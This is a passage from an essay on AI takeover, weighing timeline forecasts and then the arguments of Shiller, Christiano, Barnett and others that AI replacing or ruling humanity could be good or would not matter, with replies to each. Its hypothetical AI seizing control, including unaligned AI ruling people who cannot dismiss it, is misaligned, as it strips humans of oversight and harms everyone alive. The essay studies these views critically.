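The slower dates come from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good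 forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20 per cent chance that no such agreement comes this century. Including that chance moves the date by which AGI is more likely than not to around 2057. A panel's agreement that AGI exists is also not the same as AGI existing. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its earlier report after a critic of its *Introducing LEAP* found an error involving a question framed this way.

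The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind a 2025 scenario called AI 2027, expects much earlier dates. Its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. It tracks several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than give up using AI to write code.
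- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI for which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in its scenario. The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

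| Forecaster | What the date refers to | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
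| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

None of these is a date for a takeover. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi distinguishes three moments: when AI gains a given capability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome (the point of no return), and, later, when AI is visibly in charge. The point of no return could come before AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because an AI that cost ten times as much as a human professional would not meet that definition but could still be dangerous. Few people give dates for a takeover, though Zvi reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks one is possible within six to twelve months.

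Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how the AI company Anthropic uses AI in its own research. It estimated that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from using AI.

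There are good reasons for caution about this estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must partly trust METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and admit that their modelling may contain errors. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the probability of an acceleration this large by November was below 4 per cent.

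The technology writer Naam makes the best recent case for slower progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasters often measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a human would need. Benchmark estimates suggest that the best systems can complete tasks of many hours. But on real work inside AI companies, Naam finds 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for faulty tasks and tools. The benchmark estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

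Part of this gap arises because the two sides measure different people's time. The benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. But Naam's figures conflict with METR's less directly than they may seem to. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and an assistant that handles only short tasks reliably can still speed up research a great deal. Still, Naam's figures are evidence against the assumption that AI will soon do the whole job without people.

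Forecasters' recent record favours earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, experts somewhat slower, and company leaders a little faster. Eighteen months is a short period, and the same people could be wrong in the other direction next time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that prominent forecasters mostly moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in the first months of 2026.

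Ng's figure of hundreds of years now looks very hard to defend, since even the slower panel gives AGI a good chance this century. A date around 2050 remains a serious position. A date of 2027 depends heavily on one company's partly secret data, and Zvi, who is very worried himself, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in that year at somewhat under 50 per cent. Being sure that the danger is decades away would require much better evidence than anyone has produced.

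### Whether a distant danger can wait

Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a distant danger can still require work now. If astronomers saw a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He also thinks Andrew Ng's comparison to worrying about overpopulation on Mars misdescribes the situation, since companies are already spending heavily to build highly capable AI. He considers this more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe when they arrive.

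An AI takeover is not certain, as the asteroid's impact is in this example, so the example shows only that distance alone is a poor reason to wait. How much to do still depends on how likely the danger is and what early work would achieve.

Ng's argument is stronger on the second of these than the joke about Mars suggests. He said that he did not know how to work productively on something so far away. Someone who tried to write rules for air traffic in 1850 would probably have planned for balloons. Early AI safety work might similarly address a kind of machine that nobody ends up building, or commit researchers to a mistaken approach that later ones have to unlearn. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, LeCun thought at the time that human-level AI would raise important issues once it was near, and that until then people should discuss them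 but not act.

But early work on overpopulation on Mars is obviously useless, as another comment in that discussion points out, so the comparison cannot show that early work on AI is useless too. Some preparation depends little on the machine's design. Universities can train researchers, and governments can practise negotiating agreements they will be able to check. Little money could have been wasted when Ng spoke, either. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the two best-known institutes working on the problem had budgets of about $1 million a year each, and Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants.

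The median date for the arrival of capable AI is a poor guide to when work on safeguards should start, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that good safeguards take 15 years to develop, that there is a 20 per cent chance of capable AI within 15 years, and that the median arrival date is 25 years away. If the work starts today, it finishes in year 15, with a 20 per cent chance of being too late. A doubter might reason that the median date leaves ten years to spare, but work that starts in ten years finishes in year 25, with a 50 per cent chance of being too late. Waiting therefore adds 30 percentage points to the chance of having capable AI without safeguards. If AI without safeguards takes over one time in five, waiting adds six percentage points to the risk of takeover.

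Suppose instead that the people who start today learn nothing useful in the first five years and so finish in year 20. If the cumulative probability of arrival rises evenly between years 15 and 25, their chance of being too late is 35 per cent, still better than 50. Starting early helps unless all ten years are wasted, perhaps because nobody can do anything useful before seeing the actual machines.

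The doubter could also argue that the safeguards would take less than 15 years. If they took two years, work could begin after ten and still finish in year 12, before the chance of arrival had reached 20 per cent. Extra money and researchers might shorten the work this much, but some parts are hard to rush, such as building trust between rival governments. The disagreement about waiting is therefore largely about how long preparation takes, which Ng's comparison does not help to settle.

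The expert panel's figures are close to those in the example. The panel gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplied together, these give roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI within 13 years of the survey. A person can accept the panel's median of 2050 and still have a strong reason to begin work that might take 15 years.

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as some forecasts suggest, a 15-year programme that starts today will finish far too late. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the industry to pause or slow down, and they say that companies are not on track to give such a system the right goals. Zvi argues that a good plan should work if the decisive events happen in 2027 and include a fallback if they take longer.

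### What would change a timing doubter's mind

Someone who doubts the timing may agree with a worried person about everything except the date. Both can want humanity to survive, think that a capable AI would probably seek power, and regard a takeover as a catastrophe. Ng allowed that overpopulation on Mars would one day be a pressing issue, with people dying of pollution. Such a doubter already accepts the moral arguments about the value of humanity, so repeating them won't help, but evidence that AI is arriving sooner should be enough to change their mind.

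Many people combine doubt about timing with other doubts. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, which is a claim about timing. He also repeated his argument that AI will improve too gradually for a sudden takeover, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. The second claim is a form of disbelief, and it would not be refuted even if advanced AI arrived sooner than expected.

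Doubters can help others test their forecasts by saying in advance what would change them, because almost any achievement can look like a special case afterwards. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a 2025 survey by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof stands, it came 14 years before 2040. That would be consistent with the experts' 60 per cent, but anyone who had expected such a result only in the late 2030s should revise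 their forecast.

LeCun can fairly reply that he had already made an exception for this. In Seoul, a month before the announcement, he said that AI merely reproduces human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. He also argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). But mathematics and software are a large part of AI research, so systems that are good only at these might help researchers find the different path LeCun thinks they need. His view of language models therefore does not by itself imply that human-like intelligence is far off.

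LeCun's complaints that driverless cars are missing and that robots cannot match an eight-year-old could serve as clear tests, but an AI might become able to take over through computers and human helpers before any robot could tidy a bedroom. Naam's measure is more useful because AI is more likely to pass it before becoming dangerous. A doubter could say, for example, that they would move their median estimate from 2050 to 2032 if AI achieved 80 per cent success on day-long research tasks inside AI companies by the end of 2027.

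People with short timelines should make similar commitments. Zvi says that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked which milestones would settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland, the reply discussed how to measure the gap between their dates but named no milestones.

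## Acceptance: arguments that a takeover could be good, and the replies

People who think an AI takeover could be good usually make one of three claims. The first, benign rule, is that AI could govern the surviving humans better than they govern themselves. The second, worthy replacement, is that humans could die out without much loss if the AI systems that followed them led lives of comparable or greater value. The third, unconditional replacement, is that AI should take our place whatever it is like.

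The claims differ in what the AI must be like. Benign rule requires it to treat people well and keep doing so, which a machine that felt nothing might manage. Worthy replacement doesn't require it to care about people, but its life must be worth living, which on most views means it must be conscious. Unconditional replacement has no requirements. An AI could therefore be an excellent ruler but a worthless successor, or the reverse, so its kindness to users is little evidence of whether it would be a worthy replacement for them.

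### Rule by AI

Humans have a poor record of governing one another, and an AI administrator might not take bribes or start wars. If people freely appointed such a system and could dismiss it, they would be delegating their power, so there would be no takeover. The harder case is an AI that treats people well but nobody can dismiss.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humans permanently lose control but survive, perhaps because AI systems care at least slightly about human welfare. Slight concern might be enough because keeping humans alive could take few resources. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build throughout the solar system would lose very little by leaving us that light. The essay compares this to conservation, where the species now under pressure are the ones that take a lot of resources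 to preserve.

But even if sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, it has no reason to do so unless it gives them some weight. An AI that cares only slightly about people may also give them a life that few would choose. Humans have made some effort to save the giant panda, but they also decide where many pandas live and which of them breed. If nobody can remove the AI from power, it also has to stay kind for as long as there are people, through every change it makes to itself, which is a much stronger requirement than being kind when it takes power. Anyone who accepts benign rule on these terms also accepts what Bales calls domination, even if the results are pleasant.

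### Machines as descendants

The best-known image of AI as a worthy replacement for humanity comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He regarded intelligent machines as children of human minds that would inherit our culture instead of our genes, and he expected biological humans to fade away as ageing parents do. On this view, objecting to the machines is like resenting your children for growing up.

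The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful. Much of what we do matters to us partly because others will come after us, and artificial offspring could be those others. A medical researcher, for example, might lose heart on learning that nobody would be alive to use the cure. A person could create artificial offspring for this reason without wanting biological humans to disappear.

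The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned the family comparison in a 2018 passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare AI systems to the corporations that people create. We can imagine automated children spreading through the universe and making strange art or, just as easily, an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and maximising something like profit. Parents also have good reason to expect a child to feel joy and grief, because the child has the same kind of brain as they do, but that reason doesn't apply to a machine.

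Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI, so that the successors would be partly us. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), doubts that this will happen by default. He notes that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but that it would be a terrible idea. A real merger with AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's. He also notes that for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects the equivalent period for AI to end before anyone can merge with it.

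Some people take the family comparison to mean that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano noticed that these people usually agree it would be bad to hand the universe to a machine that only wanted paperclips, but they don't expect anyone to build one. So their acceptance of replacement does depend on what the AI values. They are confident that its values will be good, perhaps because they think good values come with intelligence.

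Anyone who welcomes replacement by AI unconditionally also has to welcome replacement by an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Effective accelerationism is a movement that wants to speed up technological progress, and Alexander quotes one of its websites as disclaiming any affinity for "biological humans or even the human mind structure". Arguments for going this far are hard to find. The argument that whatever outcompetes us deserves to replace us applies equally to a virus that kills everyone.

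### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes a careful case for worthy replacement. It has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human weaknesses such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy.
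3. We should make future generations much better off whenever we would give up comparatively little by doing it, even if different beings then come to exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.

He concludes that once such creatures are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to them. He has in mind people having artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation being much smaller than the last, rather than force or suicide. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing for us to do as a species, and he would not bar anyone from having natural children.

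Shiller defends the Future Beneficence Principle by starting from a duty that most people already accept. Suppose we keep polluting for a small economic gain and leave a ruined climate. This seems wrong, even though our policy affects who meets whom and has children, so the people who suffer would never have existed under a cleaner policy. When our choice determines who will exist, we cannot raise or lower the well-being of particular future people. We can only choose between a better-off group and a worse-off one, so a duty not to choose the worse-off group is also a duty to choose the better-off one. Shiller adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we might have to reject nearly all of them.

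He also answers three objections. Some people think struggle and imperfection give life its depth. He replies that designers could include as much imperfection as was good for the creatures, and that we are unlikely to happen to have exactly the right amount ourselves. Others would rather perfect human beings. He replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. Others value humanity for its contribution to diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could vary more than we do, and that we could in any case keep a token number of humans in small communities.

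That last concession seems to undermine his conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten million humans used a thousandth of the world's resources. The artificial population could still be 99.9 per cent as large as it would be without them. If humanity's survival is worth more than the remaining 0.1 per cent, we should keep the humans rather than engineer their extinction.

Shiller's second premise is that we can make our creations deeply caring, loyal and respectful, which is close to what alignment researchers are trying to do and have not yet managed. His argument therefore doesn't support a takeover by AI whose makers failed at this. It also doesn't support a takeover that kills people, because the Future Beneficence Principle applies only when we would have to sacrifice little. Shiller is defending a voluntary succession, which would not be a takeover if everyone agreed to it.

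Shiller accepts that some readers will find the conclusion so hard to believe that they treat the paper as a proof that one of its premises is false. He thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was real. But he warns that this doubt does not answer the moral question, and that a better understanding of minds could remove the doubt.

### AI that nobody managed to align

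Shiller's artificial creatures are what their designers wanted, but Christiano asked about unaligned AI, whose goals differ from ours. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later essay on his post, describes the possibility he raised as an AI that is valuable by its own standards and even by ours. Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must produce a future about nine tenths as good as that one with aligned AI.

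Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would pass this test. His example, which he admitted was implausible, was a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation and is released once we have seen that it is kind. Such beings would be like friendly aliens, and he thought the golden rule might apply to them. An AI that learns from rewards for doing office work has much less in common with us. He guessed that letting unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the expected value lost by failing to align it, but he thought more reflection could move the figure to zero or to more than 90 per cent.

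He also distinguished between whether an AI's experiences matter and whether its goals are good. A tyrant's pain matters, but that is no reason to leave him in charge. Similarly, we might owe a conscious AI decent treatment and still be foolish to give it control of the universe.

Barnett is more hopeful about unaligned AI. He considers how a total utilitarian, who judges a future by the total well-being or satisfied preferences in it, should regard work on alignment, and he tentatively concludes that its value is unclear and may be close to zero. AI systems will satisfy their preferences whether or not those preferences match ours, and he gives several reasons to think this could be as valuable as satisfying our own:

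- Consciousness may be common in complex minds. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once.
- An odd goal can still bring real satisfaction. A person's desire for a luxury watch is about as arbitrary as a desire for paperclips.
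- AI that learns from human writing will probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable, even if it doesn't share our exact preferences.
- Most humans are not utilitarians. They would rather preserve a wilderness than fill it with data centres full of happy minds.

In a comment on the post, Ryan objected that Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. He argued that somebody who sets out to create good lives can create far more of them than would arise as a by-product of ordinary consumption, so the important question is whether humans or unaligned AI systems would include more individuals who try to do this.

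Another commenter, Rohin, used a toy model to argue that humans would. In the model, a million sets of values fit human moral concepts, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. An aligned AI that weighs humanity's thousand equally gives yours a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI that picks its values at random from the million gives yours an expected weight of one in a million, however many it picks, so the aligned AI is a thousand times better for you.

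Barnett replied that the next generation of humans will also have different values, and that few people consider this a catastrophe. He also thought that the goal of creating good experiences is simple enough for many kinds of mind to arrive at. Rohin answered that he shares far more background with future humans than with AI, and that human utilitarians probably care about good experiences because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy. He was less sure that AI would feel any of these.

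The size of the advantage Rohin gives aligned AI depends on the assumption that unaligned AI's values are random. If there were a one in ten chance that training left it with humanity's values, the expected weight on yours would be about one in ten thousand, and aligned AI would be only ten times better. This helps Barnett less than it may seem to, because he expects developers to put strong pressure on AI to be altruistic and kind. The case for welcoming unaligned AI is then strongest for AI that is kind because people trained it to be, and, as Rohin pointed out, such AI is partly aligned.

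### The conditions, and whether anyone could check them

Alexander says he could take either side of the debate, depending on the successor. In his optimistic story, AI systems resemble R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, set off to colonise the galaxy and remember humans fondly. They have political squabbles, build monuments and make art, though their art would mean no more to us than *Ulysses* would to a caveman. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip machine kills everyone and erases all records of human history.

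He would want a successor to be conscious, to consist of distinct individuals and to care about things like art, science and philosophy. Others ask for something like love, or for continuity with human culture. Before handing over control, people would need some way to tell whether a particular AI met these conditions.

Consciousness is the most important condition and probably the hardest to check. One proposed test is to ask a machine about ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experiences, on the assumption that a conscious being will grasp them easily. But language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about these subjects, and the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça note in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) that an advanced one could easily pass unless its developers had restricted what it learned. Researchers could look inside the machine instead, but what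 they should look for depends on which theory of consciousness is right, and nobody knows which is. Barnett thinks sophisticated AI would be conscious on some leading theories, such as global workspace theory, which explains consciousness by the way a mind shares information among its parts. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI has nothing like them.

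It is easier to learn whether an AI society has distinct individuals, at least at first. Millions of copies of a model can run at once, but Alexander is unsure whether they would work together as a nation or a hive mind. Curiosity about physics would probably survive, since even an AI built only to make paperclips would need physics, but art is less certain to. AI already writes songs, but it does so because people ask. Alexander thinks humans may make art mainly to impress one another. If so, AI systems with no rivals to impress might stop making it once they had no human audience. Continuity with human culture is also hard to judge, because an AI can know human poetry without caring whether anyone reads it again.

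A test before the handover would show only what the successor was like at the time, and it will presumably redesign itself afterward. Companies can also train AI to seem sympathetic. Christiano worried about an automated PepsiCo that was better than humans at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubted it looked like a moral monster.

Alexander concludes that the kind of AI he would be comfortable with will not appear by default, and that making a successor we can be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we can trust. If he is right, people who would accept a takeover under certain conditions should want much of the same safety research as people who fear one.

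### A successor as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça would turn to artificial successors only if something such as irreversible climate change or an incurable virus were about to end humanity. They think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to save them first. If that failed, they would build humanoid robots that studied particular people and learned to reproduce their voices, memories, tastes and affections. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to replace her sick daughter with a robot if the girl dies. An algorithm would choose which people to copy and which traits to keep, because Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voters could settle this.

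These robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça argue that they would still preserve part of what is valuable about humanity, because they could carry on our knowledge, treat each other well, and perhaps restart sentient life from chemicals. Restarting life would clearly be worthwhile, since it would bring back beings that can feel. The value of robots treating each other well is less clear, since none of them would suffer if treated badly. Lavazza and Vilaça call this an intermediate kind of value, and accept that the philosopher Peter Singer would probably consider it merely instrumental.

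If extinction is certain, any successor worth more than nothing is an improvement, so the standard is much lower than Christiano's nine tenths. But this does not help justify a takeover in which the AI itself ends humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed us would still embody much of what humans had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother Abel and had both good and bad descendants, but the possibility of good descendants is a poor reason to want a murder.

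### Speciesism and partiality

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, and accepters such as Google's co-founder Larry Page have called people who prefer humans to digital minds speciesist. Barnett applies the term to the view that the survival of the human species matters beyond the lives of individual people. On this view, an AI civilisation could not be just as valuable, even in principle. He adds that someone who holds it could favour delaying a cure for ageing by a century to reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die early. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he suspects that a bias towards humans also explains why people concerned with the long-term future prioritise human control. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias towards one's own race or sex.

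Nina Panickssery, a critic of successionism, argues that it is legitimate to favour one's own kind. The usual comparison is with parents, who put their own children first without believing that other children are worth less. Perhaps humanity may favour its own future in the same way.

Alexander tests the charge of speciesism by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own, but he bets that even Page would side with the humans. He also asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. This is a good reply, but it does not depend on partiality, since anyone may object to being killed without preferring their own group.

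A case in which nobody dies is a better test of partiality. Suppose a couple can choose between a human child and an artificial child who would have a somewhat better life. Most people would think the couple are free to choose the human child, and Shiller himself allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may give them this freedom. So partiality can justify refusing to make way for artificial beings.

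Favouring humanity can't justify ignoring the interests of AI systems that already exist, just as parents may feed their own child first but may not take food from a neighbour's child. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI that deserves moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating it and letting it become a threat. The methods that keep humans in charge might wrong the machines. Barnett is therefore right to object to anyone who says that AI could never matter morally, but his objection is much weaker against people who accept that it could and still want humanity to continue.

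### Value for whom

Another objection is that something is good only if it is good for someone. A future full of happy machines would be good for the machines, but if we never build them, nobody misses out or has grounds to complain that humans carried on instead.

Shiller's example of the ruined climate is a problem for this objection. The people who suffer in that future would not have existed under a different policy, so they could not complain that it would have made them better off, yet most of us think we would have done wrong. The objector can answer that we owe decent lives to whoever will exist, but do not owe anyone existence. Unlike ruining the climate, declining to build happy machines leaves nobody with a bad life. Shiller could reply that the Earth will support some future population anyway, so we should choose the one that will be better off. The dispute then returns to whether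 we may prefer our own descendants.

The objection is stronger when applied to people who are already alive. If AI kills them, they lose the rest of their lives, and the successors' happiness does not compensate them.

### A trade that nobody can reverse

Handing the world to an AI successor is risky if nobody knows whether it is conscious, because the handover may be irreversible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human future is worth 100, and that an AI future is worth 120 if the AI is conscious and 0 if it is not. If the chances are even, handing over now has an expected value of 60. Waiting to find out, and handing over only if the AI is conscious, has an expected value of 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 100, or 110. If people never find out and so keep control, they still have 100. On these figures, handing over without knowing is better than never handing over only if the chance of consciousness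 is above 83 per cent.

Christiano prefers aligned AI for much the same reason, because it leaves people the option of choosing a successor later. A commenter made this point to Barnett, who replied that it arbitrarily favors human values. He argued that today's humans will die and be replaced in any case, either by new humans or by AI. In terms of the example, he doubts that the human future is worth 100. If it were worth only 50, handing over now would be better than never handing over. Waiting to find out would still be best, with an expected value of 85, provided that people could find out and would act on what they learned.

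### Consent

Barnett says extinction from AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, but he thinks this would not be far worse than billions of people dying of ageing over several decades. If AI might cure ageing, he argues, developing it quickly could be in the interest of people now alive, even at considerable risk. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which, under one assumption about how much people value extra wealth, the gains from AI could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under other standard assumptions, the acceptable risk is much smaller unless AI also greatly reduces ordinary deaths.

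About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by ten years would result in about 600 million more deaths, or 7.5 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only the lives of people now living, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 7.5 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half of the deaths, the threshold falls to 3.75 points.

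People who reason this way accept a gamble and hope that the takeover never happens. They also have to say who has the right to take that gamble for everyone else. Barnett compares the risk with driving, which most people accept even though the lifetime chance of dying in a car is above 1 per cent. But drivers mostly choose to travel by car, whereas a company that builds dangerous AI exposes billions of people to a risk they have not agreed to.

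Alexander thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property outweigh any comparison of the two civilisations' value. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not want to replace us by force. He also says that if the aliens want to kill humanity, they are not as superior as they think. The same is true of AI, so a violent takeover would be evidence that the successor did not deserve to win.

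Suppose, however, that the successor really is conscious, kind to its own members and happier than we are. We would then no longer have to worry about giving up humanity without knowing what would replace it. Humans could still choose to carry on out of partiality to their own kind, though they wouldn't be obliged to. The objection that humans haven't consented to being replaced is as strong as before, because it doesn't depend on the successor having faults.

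Accepters who take consent seriously can support only something like Shiller's voluntary succession, which might never be complete. If people remain free to have natural children, some will, and their descendants may want children too. Humans would then survive as a minority in a mostly artificial world unless somebody forced them to stop having children.

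## Indifference: arguments that human extinction would not matter, and the replies

People who would welcome an AI successor still want something valuable to come after us, whereas people who are indifferent to extinction think nothing would be lost if humanity ended and nobody took its place. Several philosophers have argued for something close to this second view. Most of them had in mind a peaceful end to humanity, so their arguments may not apply to an AI takeover that kills people.

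### Four views that sound like indifference

A person is indifferent to human extinction only if they think it would not matter. Others who seem unconcerned about AI wiping us out may be fatalists, who think nobody can prevent it, or may put other problems first. Both groups still think extinction would be bad. Someone who thinks it would be good, perhaps because it would end a great deal of suffering, has a preference and so is not strictly indifferent either.

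If a button could remove all risk of extinction without any sacrifice, the fatalist and the person with other priorities would press it immediately. Someone who thinks extinction would be good would not press it. The indifferent person might say that pressing it makes no difference, but they would probably hesitate when they remembered that they and their friends would die too.

### Nobody misses out by never being born

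The philosopher Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise people psychologically. She judges these reasons by contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rejecting a principle requires a complaint about what it would do to someone. People who never exist have no complaints, and a civilisation is not a person, so she accepts only the reasons about pain, death and trauma. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children and lived out a contented life, nobody would have done anything wrong.

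Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in such theories rules out claims by people who do not yet exist. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that being brought into existence can benefit a person because their life may be good for them, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. If existence can be a benefit, perhaps a possible person can have a claim to it. But it is hard to say who would hold an unmet claim, since that person would never exist. The reply shows that Finneron-Burns's premise needs a defence, but it gives little reason to think the premise false.

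Another argument starts from the fact that humanity will die out eventually whatever we do. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when this happens. Similarly, a good play might be no better for running another hour. But Lenman thinks people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want their children to outlive them, and that this wish can be central to a good life. It can be outweighed, for instance if the successors would suffer badly. Someone who accepts all of this cares about extinction for personal reasons and is not really indifferent to it.

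Behind both arguments is a common thought that philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, which is that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses an objection to it from the philosopher John Broome, who calls this kind of neutrality greedy. An example with invented figures shows what he means. A hundred people each have a well-being of 10, and there are three possibilities:

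- A: they have no children.
- B: they have one child, whose well-being is 6.
- C: they have one child, whose well-being is 8, but one of the hundred, Ann, falls to 9.

C is better than B, because the child gains more than Ann loses. If A were better than C, it would therefore be better than B. But neutrality implies that A is not better than B, so A cannot be better than C either. C differs from A only in a supposedly neutral birth and a harm to Ann, so the birth must have offset the harm.

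The same can happen when people are removed from the future instead of added to it. Someone who relies on neutrality may then be unable to say that even a massacre that ended humanity would make the world worse. Finneron-Burns avoids this problem because her argument depends on who has a complaint, not on which world is better overall, and the people who die in a massacre plainly have a complaint.

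### Why some people think extinction would be good

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. A person who never exists therefore avoids all the pain of life without being deprived of anything. By this reasoning, even one pinprick in an otherwise blissful life would make it better never to have lived. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and that it would be better if humanity died out.

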